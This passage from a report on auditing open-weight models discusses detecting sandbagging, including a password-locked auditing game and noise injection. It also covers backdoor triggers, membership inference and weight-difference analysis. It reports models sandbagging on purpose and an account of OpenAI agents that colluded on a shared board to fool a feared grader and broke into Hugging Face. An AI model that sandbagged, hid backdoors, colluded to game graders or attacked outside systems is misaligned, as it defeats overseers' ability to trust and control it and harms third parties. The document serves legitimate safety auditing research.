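Small differences between tools deserve caution. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their adapter and 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for assisted text completion, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

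### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the investigator more successful. They give three reasons.

In two thirds of the audits that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never tried it. Investigators that could prefill the start of the model's reply often chose an opening the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model improved results largely by using these tools itself.

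Tools can also mislead an investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these up. The ready-made test conversations concentrated on dramatic misbehaviour such as sabotage. Investigators who read summaries of them questioned the suspect model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. Half of those who read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. The summaries' effect varied by behaviour. Investigators who had them caught models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them, but caught models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

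Accurate evidence still needs interpretation. On the model that writes code to fit the known tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Human auditors might do better, since the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026, but they would also have to form a hypothesis from such hints.

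AuditBench measures how often an investigator misses a planted behaviour, but not how often one is reported in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one. The investigator also gets ten guesses, marked by a grader who knows the answer, and a real auditor has no such grader. Ordinary chat exposed one version of the model that opposes AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. At that rate, an auditor would need 47 independent audits for a 95% chance of at least one correct guess. Those audits would produce 470 guesses, and the auditor would have to find out which were true.

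### The sandbagging game

Low scores on the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reflect low ability only if the models were not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game designed to test whether auditors can detect sandbagging.

One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these models still had the ability being tested. The other three were not built to underperform, but the team could give any of the five harmless quirks to confuse the auditors.

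The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the weights and the test transcripts. They also had a small model that they knew to be sound. To imitate an audit of a single model from an unknown source, the rules barred them from working out which public models the five came from. They had 160 person-hours without any training of the models, then 80 more in which they could train them. This is how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

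| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one of the five models at first and two at the end. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors may have exaggerated their confidence, since an accusation needed at least 90% confidence to win, but they also wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

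The auditors made their most embarrassing mistake with Yew, a copy of the small model they already trusted, padded with extra layers that do nothing. They expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look unintentional. In an easier practice game, where one model had learned from instructions to do badly, some of its errors were obviously intentional and the auditors caught it.

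Trying different prompts gave the auditors misleading results. They hoped that some prompts would improve a sandbagging model's score much more than a sound model's, but Cedar, which was sandbagging, improved less than Yew, which was not. Even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could raise a sound model's score.

The auditors got better results from probes, which they trained to distinguish a model's activations on honest statements from those on dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were elevated on many tests. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, a habit the other team had planted to set them off. The auditors had no good way to correct for this, so they largely ignored the probes, which were their best evidence against Cedar.

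Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on the two sandbagging models. The models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is a useful signal, but the adapter's training had included other sandbagging models, and using it required knowing the original public model, which the game's rules forbade.

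The game had two sandbagging models, and the auditors caught one of them in each phase, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

### One correct example

Once the auditors could train the models, they picked one problem that the suspected model had trouble with, took a correct solution from a stronger model, and trained the suspected model on that single example repeatedly. They then tested it on the other problems.

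This method raised Cedar's score above the level that the password unlocked on every test where Cedar was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before they could try it on Oak with hacking puzzles. When the organisers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, so the method would probably have exposed Oak too.

The method also raised some sound models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors continued to accuse it of concealing ability. The trusted small model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could repeat the winning game from its example. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to inflate any model's gain.

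Training on a different task was less reliable. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost every task. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and training it on examples from other tasks barely changed its score on them. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed hidden abilities in earlier studies, didn't raise either model's scores.

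Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor can try to remove it by training every model and using the higher of the scores from before and after training. Detecting it requires explaining why the score rose, which is harder because training can cause much the same rise in a model that wasn't sandbagging but had been poorly prompted.

### Noise injection

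In noise injection, which needs no examples, the auditor adds small random numbers to the model's weights and reruns the test. Random damage should lower a model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever suppresses the ability before it destroys the ability itself, raising the score for a while.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They drew the noise from a normal distribution centred on zero and increased its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated the process with five sets of random numbers, for about 500 runs of each test, and calculated an *improvement ratio*:

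*φ* = *m*/*b*

Here *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with noise. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly without noise and 45% at the best noise level, *φ* is 1.5. Models without concealed abilities usually have a *φ* slightly above 1, because the best of many noisy runs will beat the baseline by luck.

In all 24 comparisons, the ratio was higher for the sandbagging version of a model than for the normal version. In the most extreme case, a model instructed to answer school science questions wrongly had a ratio of 10.3, compared with 1.03 for its normal version. The smallest difference was 1.18 against 1.07. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't been trained on.

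In one of these cases, Mistral Large underperformed on a mathematics test despite instructions to do its best, after it came across a note warning that a high score would prevent its deployment. Its ratio was 1.5, compared with about 1.1 when the note warned against a low score.

The ratio depends on the starting score. A 20-point recovery gives a ratio of 5 for a model that started at 5%, but only 1.33 for one that started at 60%. A model that holds back a little on a test it mostly passes will therefore look almost the same as one that isn't holding back.

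Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game, with much weaker results. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where it performed well. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but its score also rose, often by nearly as much, when the password had already unlocked its ability. When the researchers simply told models to sandbag, the ratio was about 2.

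Adding noise thus works well for detecting models that were instructed to underperform, but less dependably for models that were trained to. It can still work on trained models, since Tice and colleagues got ratios of 3 and 5 on two password-locked ones. A rise in performance under noise is a good reason to look further, but its absence is poor evidence that a model did its best.

### What further training adds to a capability claim

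*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, or training on correct examples, as the most widely used way to recover a hidden ability. If training on one solved puzzle raises a model's score on many different puzzles by 35 points, the model probably had most of the needed ability already, because a single example can't teach much. This inference fails when the example contains the answer to the test, as it did for tic-tac-toe, so an auditor has to watch for such cases.

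An auditor of an open-weight model can report the score a checkpoint reaches after training on one example without deciding whether anyone hid the ability. Any user with the weights and enough hardware could train the model the same way and get the same result. A higher score after training can't establish that the developer trained the model to hide the ability.

Failure to raise the score is much weaker evidence. The examples may have been poor or come from the wrong task, as with Oak, or the auditor may have stopped too soon. For some dangerous abilities, nobody can write correct examples because the task is open-ended or no trusted person or model can do it.

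Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward success. If a model shows an ability in one attempt in 10,000, an auditor's training run of 800 attempts has only about an 8% chance of including at least one success. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) planted underperformance that withstood reinforcement learning in some models. Supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the ability, and random noise temporarily restored part of it. An auditor who had tried only reinforcement learning on those models would have reported that the ability was missing.

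Fine-tuning can also expose a habit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, randomly chosen fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should pick it up from fewer weights than a model that doesn't. They measure this with the ratio

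*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction *p*) / (strength after training all of them)

The first test used models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attempts to provoke the misbehaviour failed to distinguish these models from sound ones, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs.

They then studied a flaw that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes responds as if it had run code that it can't run. With 5% of the trainable weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search by other researchers had never found in the model.

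The auditor still has to guess the behaviour first and find a suitable fraction of the weights to train, since training too many teaches the behaviour to every model. Some behaviours may also be harder to learn than others. Models had trouble learning to leave tasks unfinished, even when they already had that flaw. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

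### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The rate at which audits miss planted flaws is useful to an auditor only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. A common objection is that planted flaws are too easy to find, because researchers usually add them by briefly training the model on one subject, which leaves traces in the network.

Szablewski and colleagues trained small open models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data from one stage of the developer's original training.

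The researchers then applied *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models made by the realistic method. When they trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk, the rate was 16.3%. All these models have only about a billion weights, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Still, a tool can be several times more likely to find a quirk in one model than in another that visibly has the same quirk.

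Other evidence suggests that planting a flaw can make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting can damage the model. Some models in an earlier public collection had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when an auditor asked it to explain a decision. The researchers also examined 19 versions of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the *logit lens*, which translates activations partway through a network into likely words. The lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training method may have affected both the knowledge and the readability, so this doesn't prove that damage hides flaws. Still, a tool could fail on a damaged model and work on a healthy one.

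A planted flaw can also be too weak to find, and it is unfair to count a miss against an auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly misbehaves. When Kane and colleagues tested their method on smaller models that come with AuditBench, they first filtered the models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour, which left seven.

Natural sandbagging may be easier to detect than trained sandbagging, at least in models that reason in writing. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases in which the prompt led a model to underperform without special training. In nearly all of them, the written reasoning showed the decision to underperform, and replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer. Cedar and Oak had been trained to underperform directly and had no need to reason about it, so reading their reasoning was unlikely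 to expose the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model with its own reasons to sandbag might adapt to the auditor's methods and be harder to detect.

Some methods have found flaws that nobody trained into the models by example. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) flagged a model that had learned to game its grader during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The prompts that stood out most described an automated grading procedure, which would have given an auditor a good idea of what to test. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, altered models' internal representations of traits such as gender while the models made simulated decisions about loans, trials, admissions and diagnoses. The decisions often changed substantially, even where changing the words in the input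 had suggested little bias. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these results, because nobody knows what other flaws the models had.

An auditor can get a more relevant miss rate by planting several flaws in copies of the model under audit, each in several ways, and having colleagues search for them blind. Open weights make this possible for anyone with enough computing power. But the most realistic way to plant a flaw is to work it into the original training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. Szablewski and colleagues could plant their quirks this way because the developers of OLMo, one of their two base models, had published its training data.

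## Comparing a checkpoint with the model it was trained from

Developers usually make a language-model agent by training an existing model further. If they release the earlier model too, an auditor can compare the two to see what the later training changed. When the training data are secret, this comparison is often the best evidence an outsider can get for an origin claim.

The auditor can subtract one model's weights from the other's, a step that made one of TrojAI's detectors more accurate. The auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, or the probabilities they give to the next token. For example, if the base model gives a word a probability of 2% and the trained model gives it 20%, the later training made that word ten times as likely in that context. These comparisons can't identify the reward used in training, because different rewards can produce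 the same behaviour.

### Whether a prompt was in the training set

Someone who owns a private set of problems may want to know whether a developer trained a model on them. Inferring this from the finished model is called *membership inference*. Most methods rely on memorisation, since a model tends to assign a text a higher probability if it was trained on that text.

This works poorly for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one. The model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, so there is no fixed answer to memorise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for changes in how the model handles a prompt:

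1. They sample eight answers to the prompt from the base model and eight from the trained model.
2. They check the answers and record each model's average score.
3. For each token in the trained model's answers, they divide the base model's probability by the trained model's to get *r*, then calculate the drift, *r* − ln *r* − 1. They average this over all the tokens and answers.
4. They also record how much more likely the trained model's answers are under the trained model than under the base model.
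5. A classifier combines these measurements into a score for the prompt.

The drift is zero if the two models give a token the same probability. If the base model gives the token a probability of 0.4 and the trained model gives it 0.8, *r* is 0.5 and the drift is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

The auditor needs the token probabilities of both models and a program that can check answers, but doesn't need gradients or training logs. A close equivalent of the base model will do. The classifier also needs example prompts already known to be in or out of the training set, and Liu and colleagues consider two ways of getting them.

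In the favourable case, the examples come from the same source as the developer's training prompts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on competition mathematics, using two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. They trained the classifier on some of the prompts and tested it on others. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while no older method exceeded 0.65. Few outsiders would have such examples, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an auditor should expect.

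In the more realistic case, the auditor trains a separate model on public problems and uses it to learn the signs of exposure. Liu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of over 0.7 with carefully chosen problems, but they trained only one such model for this test. A classifier built for one size of model worked fairly well on the other size. Switching between GRPO and DAPO reduced performance much more than switching sizes, and an outsider may not know which algorithm the developer used.

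### Why some training prompts leave no trace

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates an *advantage* for each one:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If four answers out of eight are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Correct answers then get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. DAPO skips such prompts, along with those where every answer is wrong.

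Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table gives the ROC-AUC for different groups of prompts:

| Model and algorithm | All prompts | Both models always right | Both models always wrong | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, GRPO | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 3 billion weights, DAPO | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 7 billion weights, GRPO | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
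| 7 billion weights, DAPO | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

The classifier did little better than chance on prompts that the base model had already mastered, which made up 23% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low score that a developer left a prompt out of training. High scores can also be wrong, mostly on easy prompts that the model never trained on but got better at through training on similar ones.

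A strict threshold reduces false accusations but misses most of the training prompts. When Liu and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the classifier caught between 7% and 15% of the training prompts. That false-alarm rate is itself uncertain because there were only 508 prompts, and 0.1% of those outside the training set is less than one prompt. Even zero false alarms among 508 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

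The training runs also repeated the prompts unusually often, 60 times in a full run. Early in training, the classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart, so a developer who uses each prompt only a few times would probably leave a fainter trace.

The method did work on a model trained in one skill that agents need, calling tools with the correct arguments. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.70, and it identified about 23% of training prompts at the strict threshold. Liu and colleagues left out code generation because their training runs on it were unstable, and they didn't test long agent tasks.

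The owner of a set of problems can more easily tell whether a developer used the whole set than whether it used a single problem, because averaging the scores of several hundred prompts can reveal a difference too small to see in any one of them. But the owner needs a comparison set of similar, equally difficult problems that the developer certainly didn't use.

### Completing a question from its opening words

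Liu and colleagues took their problems from the test portion of MATH, a public collection, to reduce the risk that Qwen2.5 had been trained on them, but this precaution probably failed.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete questions from MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, word for word after seeing the first 60% of each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the questions without seeing how they ended.

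All three models completed 0% of the questions in LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5. Some endings are easy to guess, and the models completed 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench questions correctly when they saw the first 80% of each one. The results on MATH-500 are far above what guessing can explain, so Qwen2.5's training data almost certainly included text containing the MATH-500 questions.

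This doesn't undermine Liu and colleagues' comparison, since the prompts they used for training and those they held back came from the same collection. It does limit what their method can show. A high score is evidence that a prompt was used in the reinforcement learning, but the model may still have seen a low-scoring prompt before that.

The completion test takes little compute and doesn't require a base model or the weights. But it can miss a question that the model saw only once or in different words, so a result of 0% doesn't prove that none of the benchmark's questions were in the training data.

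Leaked questions can also distort a comparison of scores before and after training. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when it was trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems. On these problems, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped the model recall memorised answers.

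Part of the apparent improvement also came from the prompt format. The base model had never trained with the conversation template and scored much worse with it than without it. It then learned to handle the template during reinforcement learning. An auditor who tests the base model only in that format will mistake skill the model already had for a result of the later training.

### Reading the subject of the training from activations

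Membership inference requires a list of suspected prompts. An auditor without one can try to find out what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this using text unrelated to the training in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

In one study, researchers ran the base model and the trained model on 10,000 random pieces of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the trained model's and averaged the result over all the texts. They translated this average difference into likely words, and also added it to the trained model's activations to see how its writing changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated words included "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the difference added wrote something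 like a cake recipe.

The researchers gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five messages to each pair of models. In tests on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, it identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 messages. Both were worse at identifying details of the training, where the first got a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

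The method worked so well because each of the 33 models had trained on a single narrow subject. When every training example concerns baking, a model can do slightly better by always leaning toward baking, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 such examples mixed with 40,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and the investigator's average grade fell to 2 or below. Most of these models still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly, so someone who wanted to hide narrow training could do so easily.

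Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. An agent trained on hundreds of kinds of task would probably be just as hard to read. The method is better suited to the many slightly modified public models that people upload than to a major developer's flagship model.

### The largest directions of weight change

An auditor can also look for structure in the weight changes themselves. Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each base matrix from the trained one and break the difference into simple parts, a procedure called singular value decomposition:

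Δ*W* = *W*(trained) − *W*(base) = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part means that if the incoming activations point in the direction *v*, the new weights push the output in the direction *u* with strength *σ*. The parts come in order of strength, so the first few are the largest changes that training made. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 parts from each of two matrices per layer.

They then run the trained model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations normally line up with each direction *u*. The monitor flags any later input whose activations fall outside that normal range. They tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it caught 67%,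 probably because the trigger words, which included "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations.

The monitor can catch a trigger only when somebody uses it. The monitor is therefore more useful to a company that runs a model than to an auditor who has to approve the model beforehand, because the auditor still has to come up with the trigger.

Editing activations along these directions can also undo some training. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with one of the models, Zephyr-RMU, which had gone through *unlearning*, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on a similar test of hacking knowledge, so much of the biology had evidently survived the unlearning.

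The researchers ran a million conversations through three public chat models to see whether the directions reveal what was in the training data. A language model then described the conversations that lined up most and least with each direction. Qwen2.5 7B had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, while Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama, so the method had identified a real habit.

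The method did less well at revealing what was in the training data. OLMo's training data are public, and political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of its later training data, but none of OLMo's directions had a description that mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a way of finding behaviours, but it also means that an auditor who finds no direction for a topic can't conclude that the topic was absent from the training data.

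### When the comparison breaks down

Some developers release only the final model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their decomposition on the trained weights alone, and it detected triggers perfectly in some models and at close to chance level in others.

Outsiders can also compare the model with other developers' models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four public models. They then use those features to reconstruct a fifth model's activations. Whatever the features can't reconstruct goes into a second dictionary, which should contain what is peculiar to the fifth model.

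They tested this by training Mistral and Qwen models to promote odd causes, such as a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. Suppressing what they had found stopped the promotion without changing unrelated behaviour. But these were small, single-subject additions, much like the ones Minder and colleagues found easy to read.

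The second dictionary also contains a lot besides hidden objectives. The shared features didn't account for 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's, so most of the variation in Qwen's activations counted as unusual. In Qwen, Wu and Che found a group of features connected with emergency powers and restrictions on the media. They describe this only as a difference from the four other models, and the finding doesn't show that anyone trained Qwen to hold particular views.

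Even with the base model, an auditor may not be able to separate several stages of training. The total change in the weights is the sum of the changes from each stage:

*W*(final) − *W*(base) = (*W*₁ − *W*(base)) + (*W*₂ − *W*₁) + … + (*W*(final) − *W*ₖ)

Here *W*₁ to *W*ₖ are the weights after each intermediate stage. An outsider who has only the first and last models knows the total change but not what each stage contributed. Narrow training at the end can be an exception. Minder and colleagues could still read it from the difference between the final model and the original pretrained one, even though that difference also included all of the chat training. For broader training, the auditor needs the intermediate checkpoints, which *Apertus 1.5* provides and most releases don't.

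*Distillation*, or training one model on another's output, causes a different problem, because it can pass on a preference that the training data never mentions. One of the 33 models was trained only on lists of numbers written by a model that had been made to prefer cats. It acquired the same preference, and the word that stood out in its activation difference was "cat". The investigator correctly identified the preference, but an auditor who took this as evidence about the training data would look for texts about cats and find none.

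The same problem affects membership inference. Suppose one developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on a private set of problems, and another developer trains a second model on the first model's answers to other problems. The second model may improve on the private set without having been trained on it, and an auditor could easily mistake that improvement for evidence of direct training.

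### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good case for these methods because the company made a specific claim about how it was trained. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills. Constantin reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

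The weights of Kimi K3 were already public, and in the announcement Moonshot promised to publish those of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. The 90.5% score, though, presumably belongs to a version that Moonshot never planned to release. An outsider who compares Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro would see the score rise by 48 points but couldn't measure the 9.5-point drop, which is relative to a model that only Moonshot has. If the figures are right, the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement that the new training would otherwise have brought (9.5 of 57.5 points).

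The removal also can't have covered all of the model's training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so any hacking material in Kimi K3's pretraining data would have affected the model before Moonshot began filtering.

Outsiders can check the 81% score if they have the test and enough hardware. They can also use the same harness and budget to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better on ordinary programming but only slightly better on exploits, that would fit Moonshot's account but not confirm it, because Moonshot could get the same pattern by training the model to refuse exploit tasks or do badly on them.

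Fine-tuning would help separate these possibilities. An auditor could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few solved hacking problems, then more, and test it on different problems each time. As a control, the auditor could do the same with another programming skill that nobody tried to remove. A return to about 90% after one or two examples would suggest the ability was there all along, as it was in the sandbagging model Cedar. A slow rise would suggest missing training, but less strongly.

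Quick recovery of hacking skill wouldn't prove that Moonshot had lied. Even without having trained on hacking, a model that programs well can learn it faster than one that programs poorly, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have learned some hacking from its predecessor's pretraining. For anyone worried about misuse, though, the speed of recovery matters more than the reason, because removing material from the training data gives little protection if a user can restore the skill in an afternoon.

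Outsiders could look for the material Moonshot says it removed by giving both models the opening words of published hacking guides. If Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete guides that Kimi K3 couldn't, the later training probably included them. That could be strong evidence against Moonshot's claim, but finding no such guides would be only weak evidence for it. Membership inference on hacking problems has the same limitation, and nobody has shown that it works on tasks like these.

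The broader comparisons are even less promising. Moonshot AI trained the new model on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that comparing models reveals little after such broad training. It is also unclear from Moonshot's description whether this training started from the released Kimi K3 or from an earlier, unreleased checkpoint. If it started from the earlier checkpoint, subtracting Kimi K3 would mix the effects of two separate rounds of training.

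A model can also lack a skill for reasons other than data filtering. Kimi K3 was already weak at hacking for such a capable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced requests for help with hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot of this kind of distillation, but the low scores don't prove it. If it happened, Kimi K3's training data would have contained little hacking material without Moonshot removing any.

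Outsiders can therefore measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks and how much work it takes to make it hack better, but they can't confirm that Moonshot removed the material. Many sets of training data could have produced a model that scores 81%, and the weights don't show which one Moonshot used.

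## What the developer's records add

Moonshot could open its records to outsiders to show what it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Developers rarely do this, but OpenAI partly opened its records in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

### OpenAI's agents and their message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a program through a specific flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of secret data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to leave notes for each other on what became a shared message board. Some then used the board to organise the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident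 was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what they received:

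- the contents of the main message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files;
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse all this.

The investigators had extensive records but could not run the main model, a prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can run it but has no records of its past.

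About 1,200 agents used the board during the period under investigation, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents began managing others. One of these managers sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could benefit only the group.

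The agents' motive was mostly to cheat on the benchmark. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be attacked through the flaw the agent has to use. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had found how to calculate their flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper, and they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

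Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but the two were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

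The agents feared that a grader would check their transcripts, but OpenAI had never set one up. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. The transcripts record what the agents believed about their reward, but the investigators needed OpenAI to tell them that this belief was false.

### What the weights could have shown

Suppose OpenAI had published the prototype's weights and nothing else. An outsider could have reached some of the same conclusions:

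| Conclusion | Could an outsider have reached it from the weights? |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | No, because this is a fact about particular days |
| Agents with impossible tasks will use a shared channel to cheat together | Yes, after building similar surroundings |
| Agents joined the attack mainly to learn about the grader | Not for the July agents, but an experiment could test the motive in new runs |
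| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Only for new runs, from their written reasoning |
| The feared grader did not exist | No |
| Something in training caused the behaviour | No, and the investigators' records did not settle it either |

The behaviour in July needed impossible tasks, an unintended communication channel, and many agents running for days. These conditions would have been hard to guess. An auditor who tests one agent at a time will never see agents organise, because a lone agent has no other agents to write to.

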